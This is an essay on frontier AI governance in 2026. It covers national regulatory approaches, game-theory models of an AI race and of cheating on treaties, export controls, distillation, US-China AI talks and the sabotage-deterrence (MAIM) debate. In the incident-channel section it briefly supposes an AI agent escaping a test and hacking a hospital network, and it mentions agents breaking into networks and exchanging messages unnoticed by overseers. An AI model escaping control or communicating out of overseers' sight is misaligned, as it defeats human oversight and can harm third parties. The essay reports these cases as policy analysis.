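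The US federal government's system for frontier models is voluntary. Trump postponed an earlier version because he feared the United States would lose its technological edge, then signed an order less than two weeks later, on 2 June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Companies may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*). The National Security Agency runs classified tests, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The White House Accord that September was also voluntary, although Trump promised a committee of about ten people to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms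 have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Trump dismissed the companies' call for a slowdown within days. He told reporters in Ireland that guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In a post the next day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, and claimed that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*). The suspension of Anthropic's models in June had shown that his claim about government power had some basis.

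Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, makes a better argument for leaving the decision to companies. He wrote that a lab that finds its own unreleased models frightening can slow down without anyone's permission. It also has a selfish reason to be careful, he argues, because it could face enormous product-liability claims if its model enabled a damaging cyberattack (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Lawsuits can deter harm that a company could afford to pay for, but they are much weaker protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. Leaving the decision to companies also doesn't help a careful lab whose competitors carry on.

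### China

China controls what AI services may tell the public more strictly than the EU or the United States. Under rules in force since August 2023, generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file the service with regulators. The filing is officially a registration but works much like a licence, because regulators test the models and can keep a service off the market. Technical requirements from 2024 call for companies to test their models on at least 2,000 questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample.

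Defenders of this system think the state is responsible for social stability and shouldn't leave it to private companies. They can also point out that Chinese regulators act quickly, and wrote separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI content in under four years. But the 2023 rules exempt research and development that companies do not offer to the Chinese public, so a company could train a very powerful model for internal use without this approval.

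Abroad, China stresses national sovereignty. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposes technological barriers between countries. China prefers to discuss common rules at the UN, where developing countries hold a majority and the United States can't choose who attends.

Open models are part of the same policy. Chinese developers let anyone download many of their best models, so a company in Kenya or Brazil can adapt one and run it on its own computers without depending on an American supplier. This makes access fairer, but it also makes the models harder to control, because nobody can recall a model once it is published.

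Chinese leaders acknowledge the danger, and the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear a system it can't control. In his speech at WAICO's launch in July, quoted by the Center for American Progress, Xi Jinping said people should "ensure that AI is always under human control". Some experts took this as a hint that China might restrict open models if they caused security problems. According to White, the head of the Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, has warned that AI could threaten the party through cyberattacks and biased information. But Hsiao reports that Chinese state media called the American proposal for a slowdown a containment strategy.

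### Britain and India

Britain has tried to influence frontier AI without regulating it. It has a well-regarded testing institute and the prestige of having started the summits. In July 2024 its new government promised legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced such a bill in Parliament by the end of 2025. Ministers could argue that a government learns more about frontier models when companies give it access voluntarily.

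That approach depends on good relations with American companies and their government. In September 2025 Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States, and American firms promised £31 billion of investment. The United States put the agreement on hold three months later in a dispute over other trade matters. In 2026 Anthropic refused to submit one of its models for testing, which exposed the same weakness. Britain is also close to the European position, having signed the Council of Europe's convention. It could therefore help write a compromise, but it has little power to make anyone accept one.

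India's AI guidelines of November 2025 include the principle "innovation over restraint". They recommend using existing laws and adding new ones only to fill gaps. The government has spent heavily on access to AI, and lets researchers and start-ups rent advanced chips for less than a dollar an hour. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the Paris summit that governance also means ensuring access for all, especially in the global South.

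Putting access to AI first is a reasonable response to how countries have made AI rules so far. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. People in those countries could lose cheaper medical advice, translation or teaching if companies slow AI development. They would also suffer from an AI catastrophe, perhaps more than people in rich countries with better cybersecurity. Putting access first makes the most sense if the worst dangers are still far off.

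India has a particular reason to distrust a treaty that freezes the current distribution of technology. It never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five countries as nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. A strict limit on AI training could look very similar, because American and Chinese companies already have their large models.

### One clause, five answers

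Under their present laws and policies, none of the five governments could accept a clause that banned training any model above a set threshold without approval by an international body. The last column of the table gives weaker commitments that each government could probably accept.

| Government | What would block the clause | What it might accept |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Act requires notification, not approval, and member states keep control of national security | Developers notify a public authority when a training run will pass the threshold, and manage the model's risks |
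| United States | Trump's policy rules out compulsory licences and global governance of AI, and a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate | Governments invite developers to submit models for voluntary security tests before release |
| China | Foreigners would have a say over Chinese companies, and a limit could keep China behind | Each state keeps advanced AI under human control, according to its own laws |
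| UK | No law requires developers to get approval, and Parliament would have to pass one | Developers let national institutes test their most capable models before release |
| India | Newcomers would need permission that the leading companies never needed | States manage severe risks together and guarantee fair access to chips and models |

All five governments could probably sign a promise to assess the severe risks of advanced AI under their own laws and share information about serious incidents. That promise would leave out the threshold, the limit on training, the approval and the international body, and would commit them to roughly what they agreed at Bletchley Park.

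The American obstacle is the most explicit. The June order, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. A later president could replace the order in a day, but ratifying a treaty would be much harder because 34 senators could block it.

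Even agreeing on a compute threshold would be difficult, because the EU's is 10²⁵ FLOP while California and New York use 10²⁶. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has extra duties in the EU, but the model falls below the American states' threshold. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The US government's tests are also classified, so other countries can't know which results would worry it.

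Regulating training is unusual, but it has been done. From October 2023 until Trump took office, an order by President Biden required American companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, including planned ones. The EU's notification duty can also begin before training ends. Both rules gave officials early warning of a training run, but not the power to refuse it.

Approval by an international body is the hardest part to accept. As recognised nuclear powers, the United States and China choose which of their civilian nuclear sites the IAEA may inspect. Both accepted international inspectors in private chemical plants, but most companies only have to declare what they make and don't need permission to make it. Congress also allowed the president to refuse any chemical inspection that might threaten national security.

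A better clause would therefore require companies to declare every training run above the threshold and let inspectors check the declarations, but leave each government to decide whether a run may proceed. Unlike the sentence that everyone could sign, it would cover training. The EU could adapt its existing notification duty, and China would not have to give a foreign official a veto over its companies. The Trump administration would probably still refuse because the declaration would be compulsory, but a future administration might see it as an extension of Biden's rule. The clause would not slow development by itself, but governments would learn from the declarations what a later limit would have to cover.

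### Different philosophies or different interests?

Governments may sincerely disagree about how to regulate. Europeans expect the state to prevent harm before it happens, many Americans prefer to let companies experiment and sue them if they cause harm, and the Chinese Communist Party puts political control first. Or governments may choose whichever principle suits their companies and their position in the AI race.

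There is good evidence that states' interests affect their positions on regulation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind systems like ChatGPT, when France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with American companies. The European Commission began to lighten its AI rules when it became more worried about Europe's competitiveness. The Trump administration objects to regulation on principle, but it quickly blocked Anthropic's models when it saw a security threat. China supports the UN bodies that can't restrict it, and open models help its companies win foreign customers.

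Interests do not fully explain these differences. The United States had much the same companies and the same rival in January 2025 as in December 2024, yet the new president immediately revoked Biden's executive order on AI. China's content rules burden its own companies. California regulates frontier developers even though it has more to lose from doing so than almost anywhere else, because most of the leading American ones are based there. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 before signing a milder law in 2025, so commercial interests probably influenced how far the state went.

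Governments' philosophies seem to best explain how they regulate AI at home, but their interests better explain why none will accept an outside limit. The Center for American Progress reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September 2026, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He could change his mind if China agreed to slow down and the United States could verify it. Two countries that slow down equally could keep their relative positions, so Trump's wish to stay ahead is a decisive objection only if he expects China to cheat, or to catch up more easily under a limit.

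If this is right, diplomats should spend less time reconciling principles and more making sure that no party loses its position by complying. They would still have to let each country carry out the agreement through its own institutions. The EU could use a regulator, the United States a national security agency and China its filing system, as long as inspectors could compare the results.

### What the public thinks about the pace

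AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

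These majorities have not produced a federal law, partly because people can agree that AI is developing "too fast" without agreeing on a policy. One person may be worried about their job, another about a child's chatbot or a data centre that raises electricity bills. A limit on training runs would help with some of these worries only indirectly. Politicians can respond with a rule on chatbots for children or a delay to a local data centre without restricting frontier development.

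Many Americans also want to stay ahead of other countries in AI. A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on American competitiveness, found that about four in five wanted safety rules even if these slowed development, and about as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least three in five must have held both views, so supporters and opponents of pacing can both claim to speak for them.

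Campaign money and the timing of elections have also mattered. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Garekar reported in September 2026 that members of Congress were under growing pressure to act before the midterm elections but had no firm plans. Politicians can agree with the public about the danger without taking on the industry, because few have yet lost office over AI.

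Public opinion also differs between countries. A 32-country survey by Ipsos (2026), *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. An earlier Ipsos survey, cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, found that 83% of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. People in China may not answer surveys freely, and their leaders don't have to win competitive elections. Even so, if the Chinese government agreed to slow AI development, it would probably have to explain the decision to a public much more optimistic about AI than Americans are.

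## Rivalry and talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but not to slow down. Each has a reason to keep racing as long as it can't be sure the other would stop. The American lead also makes agreement harder, because Washington fears losing it and Beijing suspects that any limit would preserve it.

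### Why two countries that fear a race may still run one

Suppose each government can either pace its AI development or race. The table below ranks the outcomes for each government from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US paces | US 3, China 3 | US 1, China 4 |
| US races | US 4, China 1 | US 2, China 2 |

The United States and China would both rather pace AI development together than race. But each country scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 points instead of the 3 they would get by pacing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

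The outcome changes if both governments believe that racing leads to a catastrophe for everyone, for instance because the winner loses control of its AI. Such an outcome is worth 0 to each of them, whoever caused it:

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US paces | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 0 |
| US races | US 0, China 0 | US 0, China 0 |

Now neither government can gain by racing, and two governments that are both pacing have no reason to stop.

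Real governments are somewhere in between, because they think a catastrophe is possible but not certain. If its probability is *q* when at least one country races, and the other payoffs are the same as in the first table, then racing against a country that paces is worth 4 × (1 − *q*) on average. Pacing together is worth 3, so racing alone is worth less once *q* is above 25%. But if China races anyway, the United States still does better by racing too, since the risk is the same either way and racing keeps it from falling behind.

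Above 25%, each government's choice depends on how much it trusts the other to pace. If both put the risk at 50%, each should pace as long as it thinks the other is more than 33% likely to do so. If both put the risk at 30%, that threshold rises to about 78%. Two governments can therefore fear a race and prefer a joint slowdown, yet still race because neither trusts the other enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that "the Chinese won't pause" is about trust, and he could sincerely believe it even if he thought the danger was high.

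### When cheating pays

Governments can replace some of that trust with a good chance of catching cheats. Suppose that a country gains *G* if it secretly breaks an agreement and nobody notices, and loses *L* if others catch it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating pays on average only when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which means *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If a cheat gains 3 points when undetected and loses 7 when caught, cheating has a positive expected gain only when the chance of detection is below 3/10, or 30%. The expected result is a gain of 1 point at a 20% chance of detection and a loss of 1 point at 40%.

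Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, as long as the penalty is large enough. But the required chance of detection rises with the value of cheating. If a government thinks that secretly building superintelligence is worth 21 instead of 3, inspectors have to catch more than 75% of attempts. A country that cheats may also keep part of its gain after being caught, because it can't unlearn how it trained a model. If it keeps half, the required chance of detection in the first example rises from 30% to about 35%.

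The formula does not account for time. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a secret project each month, their chance of noticing it within four months is 34%. Inspections at that rate are enough to deter a slow project but not one that finishes in a week.

The model also leaves out much of the politics. It treats each country as one player, although companies make many of the decisions and may hide things from their own governments. It includes no third country that could overtake the two. It assumes that both see the same risks, that nobody raises a false alarm, and that someone will impose the penalty. It has only one round, whereas real governments deal with each other for decades and can reward good behaviour, which makes cooperation easier.

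Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking less care. In this race, the danger can increase when the teams know each other's progress, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind may skimp on safety to catch up. Inspectors would avoid this problem if they checked compliance without revealing how capable each side's AI models are.

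### How big the American lead is

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and American models had led its index throughout.

This is the best public measure, but it covers only models that outsiders can test. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead could be longer. It could also be shorter if Chinese companies are holding models back, but they have less reason to, since they compete partly by publishing good models quickly. Test scores also don't measure how widely a country's businesses and armed forces use AI.

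The United States probably leads China by more in computing power than in the ability of its models. In a 2025 sample of the world's AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that about 75% of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. This advantage would become more important if AI systems did most of the research, since a company with more chips could then run more AI researchers. If research speeds up a great deal, a seven-month lead could also mean a much larger difference in ability than it did in 2023.

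### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has several times changed which chips it restricts. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the much faster H200.

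Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Stan wrote in September 2026 that the licensed chips were still not moving (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In November Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips.

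Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to cover overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, reported on 24 November that Washington had also blacklisted Megaspeed and other companies in South-East Asia, one of which had links to Alibaba.

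There is good evidence that the controls have hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. But the controls have not stopped these companies from staying within months of the frontier. They have also pushed Beijing to build its own chip industry, which could make an agreement harder to verify later, because inspectors could more easily count chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan than chips from Chinese factories.

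The controls also make diplomacy harder. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. *外交部：中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) quotes the spokeswoman Mao Ning objecting to "closed and exclusive" groups and to drawing ideological lines in AI. If the United States asks China to accept a limit on training while denying it chips, Chinese officials will probably see both as parts of one plan to hold China back. But American negotiators could also offer to relax some of the controls in return for inspections.

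### Copying a model through its answers

Chinese companies can also narrow the gap by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This usually costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. Companies routinely distill their own models to make small ones that are cheap to run, but the leading American developers forbid competitors to distill theirs.

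In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier.

The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and they support tighter controls on China. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models. Distillation can't explain all of China's progress. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and hid its detailed reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from copying it. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, about four months later and published its method. Seeing that the approach worked may have helped DeepSeek as much as any of o1's answers.

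### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

Trump and many others argue that if American companies slow down, China will overtake them. Supporters of pacing reply that China would slow down too, because its companies learn so much from American models and research. Both could be right, depending on how much each country slows.

If the American lead is seven months, and both countries now advance at the same speed, the time China needs to catch up is the lead divided by the difference between their new speeds:

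| US speed, compared with today | Chinese speed, compared with today | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 100% | 7 months |
| Stopped | 60% | About 12 months |
| 50% | 100% | 14 months |
| 50% | 75% | 28 months |
| 50% | 50% | Never |

The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after an American halt, which fits the second row. This implies that China would keep about 60% of its speed without new American work to follow. Nobody has measured this figure directly. It would probably fall at first, as Chinese companies ran out of things to copy, then rise again as they put more effort into original research.

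The claim is therefore correct about a long halt by the United States alone, but it is much weaker against the proposals American companies have made. Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period to cause a delay of roughly two months, which would use up less than a third of a seven-month lead even if China didn't slow at all. A country that wanted to make the most of a short slowdown would also protect its models from theft and copying.

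If companies had to delay the release of new models, Chinese developers would have to wait for anything new to copy. Amodei's waiting period covers only research, so Chinese developers could begin copying a new model as soon as the company released it.

### Talks under President Biden

The two governments first agreed to talk about AI in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, where the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

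The United States and China cooperated more at the UN, where each supported the other's nonbinding General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one was about help for developing countries.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It is the clearest limit on AI that the two countries have agreed to, but it was easy to accept because neither was planning to let a machine make that decision. The statement covers only nuclear use and is not a treaty, and neither country lets outsiders inspect its nuclear command systems to verify compliance.

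Unrelated disputes can easily interrupt talks of this kind. In July 2024 China suspended discussions on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

### The agreement of September 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI guardrails at the Beijing meeting but signed nothing, as Stan reported.

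The first results came in September, when officials discussed AI during trade talks held just before Xi's visit. China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives a brief Chinese version of the announcement. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes the White House version, in which the two countries would hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

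The two accounts overlap only in part, and American officials later announced more:

| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| A channel for AI incidents | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| A next round of the dialogue in November | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" | The White House says both agreed to it | Still says "artificial intelligence" |
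| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent expected it | Not in its September announcement |
| Human involvement in all military decisions that use AI | Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed to it in November | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also lists the new name among the agreed points in the White House's account. The name is trivial, but the disagreement shows the risk of relying on one government's account of a meeting. China's foreign ministry separately announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communication, though its one-page statement gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

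An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and broke into an American hospital network, American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state and retaliate. They might hold back if Beijing could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and how to stop the agent. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 suggest that the reverse could realistically happen, with an American company's agent breaking into a Chinese network.

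But the two governments have published almost nothing about how the channel would work. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that officials haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government also can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI didn't notice for months that its agents were sending each other messages.

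Some people have compared the channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A less encouraging precedent is from February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Chinese commentators have asked for more detail too. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said the two countries left specific questions for November because time was short. It suggests three subjects for the next round. The first is agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. The second is deciding which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report. The third is giving China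 a full part in wider discussions of AI governance and bringing in more countries. The second suggestion is surprisingly strict because it includes consequences for not reporting, but the commentary doesn't commit the government.

Neither government presented the September agreement as a step towards slowing AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's foreign ministry said it was ready to keep talking through the new dialogue but still wanted the UN to play the central role.

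### Did the November dialogue take place?

As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the formal dialogue had met again. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and the spokeswoman referred the question to another department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026). 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He hoped to exchange good practices for testing advanced models and keeping them under human control. The report also lists the incident channel among his aims, although the leaders had already agreed to it in September.

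On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, an essay for Caixin by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the next round of talks as planned for November. Officials may have met privately or counted the conversations in Shenzhen as the promised round, but there is no public record of an agenda, a list of participants or a result.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They discussed AI along with trade, Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Sources had said in October that the two governments hoped to announce something on AI, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

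The most specific result is known only from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This would go well beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024, since it could cover cyberattacks or drone swarms. But limiting the second point to "major military actions" could still allow AI to act autonomously in smaller ones, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan in advance.

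China's public account was more general than Bessent's. According to a Caixin headline on the day of the meeting, Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm a commitment about armed forces, and Xi had been saying much the same for months.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It didn't describe them, and Bessent didn't mention them in his account. The phrase may refer only to the understanding on human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump used the summit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

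Trump and Xi also held their first three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) mentions agreements on energy and nuclear risks but none on AI.

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks the two sides may prefer to build trust by starting with easy subjects such as farm trade (quoted in Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This approach is sensible but slow. Abiri points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

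### The G20 in Florida

Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf club near Miami. Both governments announced the plan in September, and Trump has since repeated that Xi will come, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda, which would leave more attention for the two leaders.

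Trade is likely to come first at the meeting. The leaders have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Neither has announced an AI agreement for the meeting. It would still be useful for them to name the officials who will run the incident channel and publish a list of the incidents it covers, since neither step would require either country to slow down.

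The link with trade helps the AI dialogue because Bessent has often met Chinese officials and can raise AI in the same talks. But if the trade truce collapses, the AI dialogue could collapse too, as the arms control talks did in 2024.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists think the two countries can restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence first, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could fail to control it and endanger everyone. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished.

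They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could respond in stages:

1. It spies on the rival's AI projects to learn how close they are.
2. It secretly damages them, for instance by having an insider or a hacker spoil a training run.
3. It openly attacks data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons.
4. As a last resort, it bombs them.

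If each side knows that the other would do this, neither should try to build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the situation already resembles this and that governments should make it more stable. They want states to explain in advance what they would attack and why, build large data centres far from cities, and share enough information to distinguish an ordinary data centre from one being used to seek dominance. They are sceptical of a moratorium because nobody could verify it.

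The plan has advantages over a treaty. Trump wouldn't need 67 votes in the Senate, and neither country would have to trust the other's promises. Sabotage also makes the consequences of being caught more severe, and the Security Council doesn't have to agree on a penalty first.

It does much less for the chance of detection, its critics' main concern. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, doubt that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough or agree on where the line is. Everyone can tell when a nuclear missile has been launched, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like the one before it. They also expect sabotage to delay a determined state without stopping it. The history of Iran's nuclear programme supports this. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed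 about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were more worried about escalation. They argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that such threats could push states towards preventive attacks and provoke a wider war. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas would be an attack on the United States, whatever China said about its purpose. Because the United States is ahead, its own data centres would be the first targets, which is awkward for American supporters of the idea.

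Hendrycks and his colleagues could answer that this danger exists whether or not anyone writes about it, and that clear warnings are safer than a surprise attack. That reply is fair if a state would go to war over a rival's AI. It is less convincing now, because American companies have been advancing quickly towards AI that does its own research, and China has publicly responded with diplomacy and complaints about chips.

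David Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a stricter version in *Refining MAIM*. He thinks the threat could work only if states drew the line much earlier, while a rival was still far enough from superintelligence for others to notice and react. They would then need to agree on the line and watch each other's data centres closely. By then the two countries would have most of what a treaty requires, including inspections, and could avoid the risk of bombing each other by signing one.
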